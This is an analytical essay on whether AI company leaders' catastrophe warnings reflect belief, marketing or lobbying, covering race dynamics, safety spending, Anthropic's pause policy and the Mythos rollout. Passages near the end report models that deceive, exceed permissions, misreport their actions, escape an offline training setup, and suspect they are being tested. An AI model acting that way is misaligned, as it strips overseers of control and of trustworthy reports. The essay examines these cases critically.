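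Between 2013 and 2023, Amodei went from doubting MIRI's scenarios to putting the risk of catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Over the same decade, AI progressed from labelling photographs to writing essays, and he moved from a Stanford laboratory to running an AI company. Either change could have altered his view, so the dates can't show whether his warning is belief, marketing or lobbying.

Christiano's statements are a partial test, because his interests changed while his view apparently didn't. He gave his 50% estimate in 2023, when he was outside the industry, and his "coin flip" estimate in November 2026, when he was a board member. The two estimates cover different events under different conditions, and he is only one person, so we can't infer much about Altman from them.

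The record is evidence against the claims that the companies made up the danger and that their main motive is distraction. It is somewhat weaker evidence against advertising as the main motive, at least in Amodei's case, though his warnings may still help sell Claude. It isn't enough to distinguish a sincere wish to restrict dangerous AI from a wish to restrict competitors, or an honest belief from one that has drifted towards the speaker's interests.

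Véliz gives two warnings that may matter more to a legislator's aide than the charge of lying. The first is that frightened people become willing to hand power to those who don't deserve it in exchange for a promise of safety. The second is that companies can end up "selling risk management while increasing systemic risk". An executive who sincerely believes the warning about AI can still gain that power.

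## Checking the number against what the company does

Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and his company keeps building the technology that might cause it. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares such decisions to a taxi driver's offer to jump a rising drawbridge. No sane passenger would agree to the jump, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

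Häggström thinks the leaders must be aware of the risk, since they talk about it so much. He suggests that they keep building because they think someone else will do it anyway, each company thinks it would be best for humanity if it got there first, their staff are confident of solving alignment in time, and the market rewards them. Confidence and money might explain the behaviour without justifying it. But if the beliefs about rivals are true, a person could be terrified of AI and still be right to build it.

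### The race argument in the companies' own words

Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet" in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. Amodei also assumed that powerful AI is coming in an essay that month, quoted by Axios, where he described humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". If people could prevent the technology from being built, a careful company would have much less reason to build it.

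Anthropic also applies the argument to countries. In its paper on two possible futures for 2028, it says that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is to avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up.

In May 2015, when proposing what became OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough.

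When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause wasn't realistic. Two years later, presenting a new version of Grok, he gave a reason to build AI that had nothing to do with making it safer, saying that even if it turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

Häggström points out that distrust has created new competitors. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of both Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group could claim that its company would be more careful, but each also added a competitor to the race.

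### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied the danger of adding competitors in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids disaster.

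A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. An enmity of 0 means the team doesn't mind who wins, and an enmity of 1 means it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. The teams all choose at the same time and can't make agreements.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team's safety level comes out as

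safety = lead over the second team ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Suppose it tried 0.5 instead. The second team could then win with a safety level just under 0.3, and would prefer that to the 0.25 it gets by letting the leader win. So the leader can't afford to be that careful.

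When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level, which is the range of possible capabilities divided by the product of the number of teams and the enmity. The table applies both formulas to a race in which capability ranges from 0 to 1, so that skill matters as much as cutting corners.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Average risk if everyone knows every capability |
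|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The model shows the direction of each effect, but these percentages are not forecasts. The 0%, for example, follows from the assumption that full precautions remove all the danger. In the model, more teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely. Surprisingly, more information does too, because a team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners.

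One exception slightly supports the race argument. An extra team can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than haste. Very capable teams feel secure enough to take precautions, and such a team is more likely to win when there are more teams in the race.

But the model leaves out the main claim of the race argument, because no team in it is more conscientious than the others. It shows how competition could make the newcomer and its rivals less safe, but not what the world might gain if the newcomer is unusually careful.

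### When joining the race lowers the risk

A simple calculation can include both. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 25% if an existing rival leads and 20% if a careful newcomer leads, and that by entering, the newcomer gets a 40% chance of leading. The risk after it enters is

0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 25% = 23%

Entry therefore lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, if it changes nothing else. But a new competitor also puts pressure on everyone to hurry. If this adds less than 2 points to the risk, whoever leads, the newcomer has made the world safer. If it adds more, the world would have been better off without it. In general, entry helps only if

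chance of leading × safety advantage > risk added by competition

A founder who accepted these figures and thought the added competition was negligible could, without contradiction, put the risk at 23% and believe that founding the company was right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

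The same founder should value an agreement to slow down far more than a lead in the race. If an agreement would reduce the risk to 10%, that would be a reduction of 13 percentage points, compared with 2 from entering the race. A leader's attitude to binding limits on every company, including their own, is therefore a fair test of whether they believe the race argument.

Some effects of joining the race can remain after a company leaves it. If Anthropic's entry added 3 points through competition, the risk would have risen to 26% and the founders would have been wrong to enter. But if they closed the company now, rivals would hire its researchers and keep using its methods, so perhaps only 1 of those 3 points would disappear. A rival would then certainly lead, and the risk would be 27%. The founders could therefore have been wrong to start the company in 2021, and its leaders could still be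 right to keep it going.

### Objections to the race argument

All these calculations rely on the company's own estimate of how much safer it is than its rivals. If the newcomer is 2 points safer rather than 5, its entry lowers the risk by only 0.8 points, and a little extra competition would cancel that out. Founders who left a company because they distrusted it are poorly placed to judge how much safer their new one is.

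METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too weak to reveal much about the overall level of risk. In August, Anthropic published a new report in which it assessed itself less favorably than it had in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

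Anthropic can reply that it publishes these reports and lets outsiders criticise them. In the foreword to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), co-founder Daniela Amodei writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". This is a reasonable reply, but being open about how careful it is doesn't show that Anthropic is 5 points safer than OpenAI.

Any company can also make this argument. Suppose four newcomers enter one after another, each believing that its carefulness will lower the risk by 2 points and that the competition it adds will raise it by 1.5. Together, they add 6 points through competition. Even if one of these careful newcomers were now certain to lead, the risk would be 26%, a point higher than if all four had stayed out. The four also can't each have had a 40% chance of leading.

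One of the four companies may really be the most careful, even if the others overrate themselves. But an outsider can't easily tell which one, and a rule that admits any company that considers itself unusually responsible will admit all four.

Häggström himself objects that nobody asked the public. He wants democratic consent, which he thinks would require elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it. He doesn't claim that every person should have a veto, since that would stop almost any large project.

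A company might answer that its rivals expose the public to a 25% risk without consent, and that it is reducing that risk. This argument works only if the race can't be stopped. We also don't accept it from surgeons, who must get consent even when an operation would clearly improve the patient's chances.

A company might also answer that it is seeking consent by asking for laws. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency is no longer enough and that governments need to play a larger role. Asking for rules is better than opposing them, but Anthropic isn't waiting for governments to respond before it builds its next model.

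Consenting once to a risk of extinction would also not cover a long series of releases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept for the sake of AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release. If every new model carried a separate 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be about 49% (0.98^35).

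### How much safety spending a number would justify

A leader's p(doom) also has implications for spending. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a planner who cares about everyone and must decide whether to build AI that can do all economically valuable work. Building it raises consumption growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, but there is some chance that everybody dies at the start.

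The answer depends heavily on θ, the number economists use to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic, and they value benefits 3% less for each year of delay. With these values, the planner should build the AI only if the risk is below 0.28%. If θ is 1, the planner should accept a risk of up to 45%. A θ of 1 puts no limit on how good life can get, but a θ of 1.5 does, and people already near that limit have little to gain from explosive growth.

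The 0.28% also depends on the assumed ratio of today's consumption to bare subsistence. You can reproduce Growiec and Prettner's results only by setting this ratio to about 47,000, probably because they measured consumption in dollars a year and treated one dollar a year as enough to live on. People that rich would have almost nothing left to gain. With a ratio of 100, which seems more plausible for a rich country, the same equations give a limit of about 6%.

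Amodei's lowest figure, 10%, is above both limits. If he accepts a θ of 1.5 and the rest of the model, he ought to think humanity shouldn't build this technology yet. He could still think Anthropic should build it, because Anthropic, unlike the model's planner, can't stop everyone.

Growiec and Prettner then suppose that nobody can stop development, and ask how much of its consumption society should give up every year, forever, to remove the risk completely. For this they use a θ of 1, which makes the answer lower. The share is

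1 − exp(−p × (ln C + g ÷ r))

where p is the risk, C is today's consumption as a multiple of subsistence, ln is the natural logarithm, g is the 30% growth rate and r is the 3% discount rate. They report the 87.5% in this table, and the other entries follow from the formula.

| Risk removed | Share of consumption worth giving up, if C is 47,000 | If C is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99.4% | 97.4% |
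| 10% | 87.5% | 76.8% |
| 5% | 64.6% | 51.8% |
| 1% | 18.7% | 13.6% |

These amounts are the most that society should pay for complete safety, which no one is offering. A research programme that might reduce the risk slightly is worth much less. But spending on AI safety is close to zero as a share of the world economy, so even someone who thinks the risk is 1% should probably want much more spending.

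The result is about society's budget and doesn't tell a company how to divide its own. But Growiec and Prettner strengthen Häggström's objection by arguing that the decision to build will probably fall to a few political leaders and chief executives, whose careers suggest that they are unusually comfortable with existential risk.

### What Anthropic spends on safety

In a rare disclosure on 17 September 2026, Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% within the part of that research carried out by AI. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, misleadingly describes this as 6% to 12% of computing resources going to "safety monitoring". The figures cover safety work in general,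 and the 12% applies only to the research carried out by AI.

Anthropic counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally, so the true safety share could be higher. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports the company's caveat that some safety research depends more on people than on computers. The data cover one week in July, which may not be typical.

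Even if the real figure were twice as large, it would look small beside a 25% chance of catastrophe. It is also well below what OpenAI once promised. In July 2023, OpenAI said that over the next four years it would give a new team working on superintelligence alignment 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that much.

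Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate how a company might divide its computing power depending on whether it is slowing down. Capabilities research takes 66% of the total at the company that isn't slowing down. At the company that is, it takes 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. If the company that isn't slowing down divided its research as Anthropic did in July, safety would get about 4% of its total computing power. Dean and Larsen also warn that companies' basic records of computing use wouldn't be reliable enough to verify a slowdown without much stronger auditing.

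Could a leader who believes in a 25% risk honestly settle for 6%? The earlier example shows how. Suppose the careful company doubles its safety work, which cuts the risk from 20% to 19% if it leads but slows it down, so that its chance of leading falls from 40% to 30%. The overall risk becomes

0.3 × 19% + 0.7 × 25% = 23.2%

which is slightly worse than the original 23%. More safety work has made the world less safe, because the company is now less likely to be the one that matters.

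The result reverses if rivals can use the research. If the research cuts the risk by one point whoever leads, the overall risk falls to 22.5%, even though the company has lost ground. Anthropic publishes much of its safety research, so it can't rely heavily on the excuse that only the leader's precautions count. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if companies coordinated on pacing. That fits the race argument, and if companies ever reach an agreement, readers can check whether the figures shift.

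### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Later versions changed what the company would do if its models improved faster than its safeguards.

| Version | If the safeguards aren't ready | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause the training of more powerful models | Loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state |
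| 2.0, October 2024 | Use temporary measures, and pause if they aren't enough | Possibly lower the safeguards if a rival reaches a dangerous level without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause alone | Consider a delay mainly if Anthropic leads the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant |

The race argument began as an emergency exception and became the reason for the whole policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in February 2026 that it wouldn't have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors pressed ahead. By similar reasoning, OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

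Anthropic's decision to release itself from its promise to pause seems to be the most damaging evidence about its conduct. The promise was the company's clearest attempt to bind itself. Anthropic abandoned it as its models were approaching the abilities the promise was meant for, as a company that never intended to pause would also have done.

A sincere company would do the same if it came to believe that its rivals wouldn't follow its example, which is roughly the explanation Anthropic gave. In the same month, Anthropic accepted a damaging fight with the Pentagon, so it was clearly still willing to accept harm for some of its principles. Either way, Anthropic can rewrite its voluntary commitments, and an investor or a legislator's aide should remember this when they hear that it has promised outside evaluators permanent access.

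### Releasing a model after calling for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to pace frontier development. Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as "our first release since we called for pacing the frontier".

Whether the release contradicted the call depends on how far it advanced the frontier, and the announcement supports both readings. It calls Opus 5.5 "the new leading model", but also states that it performs at the level of Claude Fable 5.1, an existing model, on most work. Much of the improvement was in cost and speed. Opus 5.5 was 40% cheaper to run than Opus 5, and it was also faster. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a test in which it audited and repaired a large body of code in under three hours, a job that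 had taken Opus 5 more than 20. Cheaper and faster models bring in customers and put pressure on competitors to respond.

According to Help Net Security, Amodei wants AI to advance at a pace that keeps safety practices ahead of what models can do, while remaining competitive with China. That principle allows a company to release a new model if it is safe enough. METR and another outside organisation tested Opus 5.5 before its release, and the model got the best scores of any Claude model on Anthropic's main alignment test. La Gaceta's *Anthropic lanza Claude Opus 5.5 en pleno debate sobre la inteligencia artificial* reports that Opus 5.5 was about 85% less likely than Opus 5 to try to break the rules it was given.

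La Gaceta also reports that Anthropic admits the model often suspects it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Häggström's main complaint about such tests is similar. They are informative only if the model isn't deceiving the testers, yet they are partly meant to find out whether it would.

Amodei had asked everyone to slow down but hadn't promised to do it alone, and Anthropic had presumably finished most of the work on Opus 5.5 before he published the essay. So the release is weak evidence that he was insincere, about as weak as the essay was as evidence that he was sincere. If Anthropic refused a slowdown that its main rivals had accepted, that would be much stronger evidence against him.

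### Withholding a model

By contrast, OpenAI said the following week, on 28 September, that it would not go ahead with its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed to meet its standards for safety and alignment. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes exceeded its permissions, and in some tests gave a false account of its own actions.

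Giving up a launch loses a company money and attention, especially the day before a developer conference. But customers don't want an assistant that lies about what it has done, so a company with no interest in extinction might also have held the model back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks, and had to weigh that persistence against the danger of unauthorised actions. This is both an ordinary product-quality problem and an early form of the problem that worries people like Christiano.

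OpenAI still expected to use the model's base for further training and for new models in the GPT-6 series, according to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026).

A less publicised decision that month is better evidence of concern about losing control. On 20 September an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline during training found a way to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, testing and some other uses of its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions. Customers had never used the model, so OpenAI is less likely to have been protecting a product, though it may have feared another embarrassment like the Hugging Face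 break-in.

Release dates are a poor guide to how fast a company is advancing, because it can keep its best model and use it to build the next one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses an unreleased Anthropic model that scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, scored 54.8%. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic may have had good reasons to hold the stronger model back, such as preventing misuse or not speeding up competitors. But for anyone who mainly fears recursive self-improvement, the most worrying use of a model is inside the company that made it. Withholding a model could look like restraint to the public even while the company's researchers used it to work faster.

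A company can use the race argument to justify a fast training schedule, a modest safety budget and even dropping its promise to pause, because each of these affects who leads. The argument is a much weaker defense of carelessness that saves no time. The Next Web reports that Anthropic, which asks the public to see it as the careful company, processed 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters switched off. Keeping them on would probably have slowed the company very little.

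## Recognising how rivals and investors use warnings

A reputation for being careful is worth money to an AI company, whether or not the company deserves it. A bank has to trust its AI supplier with customers' data, and legislators would rather take advice about AI from a responsible firm. Warning the public about AI is one way to earn that trust, which gives rivals a reason to attack the warnings. Many arguments about whether AI could end the world are therefore also about which companies get to sell which products.

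### Advertising carefulness

In July 2026 Anthropic released a commercial about asking the "hard questions" about AI. Landymore (2026) interpreted its message much as his headline puts it: *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*. The commercial was unusual, since the AI commercials Serazio describes promote convenience.

The commercial helps Anthropic sell Claude only if viewers accept a version of the race argument aimed at customers, that AI is coming anyway and they should buy it from a careful company. Fear alone might lead them to avoid AI altogether.

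Volvo has advertised the safety of its cars for decades. That doesn't make the danger of car crashes any less real, but it does give you a reason to check Volvo's crash tests instead of taking its word.

### Restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

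Anthropic warned that AI hacking abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who wouldn't use them safely, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The warning included no p(doom), but it raised the same question of whether a company describing its product's dangers is admitting a risk or boasting about the product's power.

Eleven outside organisations joined Project Glasswing as launch partners so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems first. They were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, though some reports, such as HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, stated that only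 the eleven partners had access.

Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in free use, or about $2 million each if shared equally. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they fed into the model and $125 per million it produced.

People with no stake in Anthropic's sales thought the restriction was reasonable. The software developer Simon Willison titled a post that day *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (Willison, 2026). Yoshua Bengio called for urgent international cooperation over the model's abilities, according to a Fortune headline.

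An earlier warning also gave people reason to doubt later ones. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Dario Amodei then worked, withheld the full version of GPT-2 because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. The model could barely stay on topic for a page, and OpenAI released it in full that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

### Altman's charge of "fear-based marketing"

On the podcast *Core Memory* two weeks after the announcement, Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing." Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes his parody of the pitch: "We have built a bomb. We were about to drop it on your head." In the parody, the company then offers to sell a bomb shelter for $100 million, but only to customers it picks.

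In the joke, Anthropic charges $100 million, but it was actually giving away roughly that amount in free use. Companies often offer free use to win customers, though, and Anthropic had already set the price they would pay later.

Altman's more serious charge was that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group, and that fear was probably the most effective way to justify it. He granted that some safety concerns were legitimate. HotNews.ro reports that he also expected "very dangerous models" that companies would have to release differently, though OpenAI would lean towards wider release.

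Sam Altman was a strange person to make this complaint about Anthropic, because he had given similar warnings. Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman accusa Anthropic* points out that he had signed a statement about extinction and told Congress that AI needed regulation. In July 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5, he told the comedian Theo Von that testing the model had made him think of the scientists who built the atomic bomb. Fortune (2025) wrote that he agreed with almost all the doubts Von raised.

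By the end of April 2026, Altman had also announced that OpenAI would at first offer its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to vetted defenders. OpenAI evidently saw a legitimate reason to restrict such a model, whatever it thought of Anthropic's publicity.

None of this refutes him. Someone who has used a sales technique may be quite good at spotting it.

### Whether Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic said

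The best independent evidence came from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. It had Mythos Preview try to break into a simulated company network, an attack that takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

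Mozilla reported that a new version of Firefox fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. An earlier Claude model had found 22 in a similar exercise.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a program that huge numbers of devices use to transfer data, was less impressed. The model's report listed five vulnerabilities in curl as confirmed, but his team accepted only one, which was of low severity. He concluded that the excitement had been mainly marketing. However, his team had already checked curl with other AI tools, which had probably found the easier flaws.

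The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI put the model on general sale, with safeguards, later in April. Anthropic had therefore described a real ability, but one that OpenAI was about to sell. This could be evidence that Anthropic was too cautious or that OpenAI wasn't cautious enough, and the test scores aren't enough to tell which.

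On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) stresses how quickly the company went from treating existing safeguards as insufficient to selling a public version. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company had filed confidentially for a share sale just over a week earlier.

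The new model, Claude Fable 5, had a filter that blocked responses on high-risk matters in biology or cybersecurity, so it was not simply Mythos Preview with its restrictions removed. In most blocked cases, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted to sell models of this class widely, once it had safeguards that worked. The June release is therefore consistent with the original warning, but it is equally consistent with a plan to build up demand and then meet it at twice the price of Opus 4.8.

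*Behold Mythos!*, a review in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that the June models led an independent index of overall ability as well as tests of cybersecurity. By then it was hard to argue that Anthropic had made up the capability in order to sell the product. But it remains debatable whether the company needed to keep the April model from the public.

### Accusations of self-interested lobbying

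Yann LeCun had earlier made a similar charge about control against Altman himself. In October 2023, days before a British government summit on AI safety, LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture. He warned that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which he called a catastrophe.

Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of this. He argued that governments should start discussing superintelligence regulation early, because it would be too late to start just before something dangerous happened.

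LeCun, who answered these warnings of catastrophe with one of his own, had an interest too. He was then at Meta, which was giving its models away, so restrictions on open release would have hurt it more than the companies he accused.

Jensen Huang made a more personal version of the charge in June 2025, when he said Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie" the next month, in a podcast interview that Fortune (2025) describes as emotionally charged. He said he had never claimed that only Anthropic should build AI and wanted companies to compete on safety. The two men also had a commercial dispute, because Amodei supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would cost Nvidia sales.

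In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" after its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of AI. Sacks also blamed the company for state laws that he thought were damaging start-ups.

Amodei replied within days. Anthropic had supported a California law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, whose strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

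The revenue threshold seems to me a good answer to Sacks's specific charge, because a company trying to crush start-ups would be unlikely to support a law that spares them. But Anthropic may still have wanted to burden its larger rivals, or preferred rules that it already follows. Sacks was a venture capitalist with many technology investments, so his sympathy for start-ups also suited his own interests.

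### The policy papers of summer 2026

In July 2026, several AI leaders published plans for superintelligence within two weeks of one another. The immediate causes were the open-weights release of Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model, and reports that the Trump administration might ban such models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes the disagreement as being about whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it.

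On 24 July Huang used his first post on X to share Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against early restrictions on open-weight models. The letter concedes that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, but argues for releasing them on safety grounds. It says that outsiders can't detect the failures of closed models, that relying on a few of them creates "a small number of single points of failure", and that defenders need models as capable as those the attackers have.

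Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reports that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. They included OpenAI, which does sell such access, but not Anthropic.

Amodei answered on 27 July in a paper on Anthropic's website. He denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models, and wrote that one "would protect US AI companies from competition, but that has never been my goal". He argued that banning American businesses from using these models wouldn't stop terrorists or foreign armies. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on large-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

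He also rejected the letter's assumption that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case.

Mark Zuckerberg followed on 28 July with a Wall Street Journal article asking whether superintelligence would be "centralized and restricted to a few institutions" or would empower everyone (quoted in Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026).

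| Leader | Danger he stressed | What he wanted | How it would help his company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | A few closed models that everyone depends on | No early restrictions on open-weight models | More organisations running their own models would need more processors |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | A few companies and governments controlling superintelligence | Wide access | Meta has struggled to match the leading closed models and can compete by giving its own away |
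| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Authoritarian states getting ahead, and misuse nobody can stop | Chip controls, limits on distillation, compulsory tests | Chinese rivals would find it harder to build cheap alternatives to Claude |

Each man warned of a danger whose remedy would help his own company. They may have chosen their warnings for that reason, but people also choose companies that fit their beliefs. Someone who fears the spread of dangerous AI is unlikely to start a business that gives it away.

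Zuckerberg's record fits the cynical reading better than the other leaders' records do. In July 2025 he wrote that the risks of superintelligence meant Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced (Nolan, 2025). A year later he was stressing the danger of too little access, and in August 2026 he published a longer essay on the subject as Meta announced a new open-weight model. Fortune (2026) said a passage about what "most other labs" were building could be a veiled reference to Meta's rivals.

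Altman tried to support both camps. He welcomed the open-weights letter, and he told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape a petition asking Washington to prepare ways of slowing AI down. More than 1,200 staff at frontier labs signed the petition. But according to Axios, he mainly used his White House meetings to preview what OpenAI's next models could do. A politician who heard about the petition and the preview in the same week would have had trouble telling the warning from the product demonstration.

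Anthropic and Huang agree that defenders need powerful models, which was Anthropic's reasoning for Project Glasswing. They disagree about what happens when attackers get the same models, a question that evidence could answer. The answer probably differs between software, which people can patch in days, and biological viruses, which they can't.

### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

In February 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, which he had co-founded and helped fund, alleging that it had abandoned its mission of developing AI safely for humanity in order to make money with Microsoft. He withdrew that case and brought a new one in federal court in August. By then he had been running a direct competitor, xAI, for more than a year, and OpenAI accused him of trying to slow down a rival.

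In a deposition that became public in February 2026, Musk compared xAI's safety record with OpenAI's. He said nobody had killed themselves because of Grok, but that people apparently had because of ChatGPT. By then, regulators in several countries were investigating xAI because Grok had made sexualised images of real people without their consent.

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, that spring. Musk's side called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has warned about AI for years, as an expert witness. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers restricted testimony about extinction, since the trial was about whether OpenAI had broken its obligations as a charity. She also remarked that it was ironic for Musk to be building an AI company despite the risks he described.

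In May the jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding. They therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or was endangering anyone. A press release would be wrong to cite the verdict as proof that OpenAI is careful, or the lawsuit as evidence that it is reckless.

Musk feared AI before he and Altman became rivals. But he thinks the whole industry creates the danger, and he competes in that industry, so his choice of whom to sue over it is also commercial.

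### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

By November 2026 the leading companies were also arguing about how much control people should voluntarily give to AI. Early that month, Altman said that if curing cancer meant losing all agency and control over the future, that would be "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Neither man named Anthropic in his remarks, which The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

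Three days later, in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited an old company slide, disclosed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". She also cited a February interview in which Amodei favoured leaving some life-and-death decisions to AI. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

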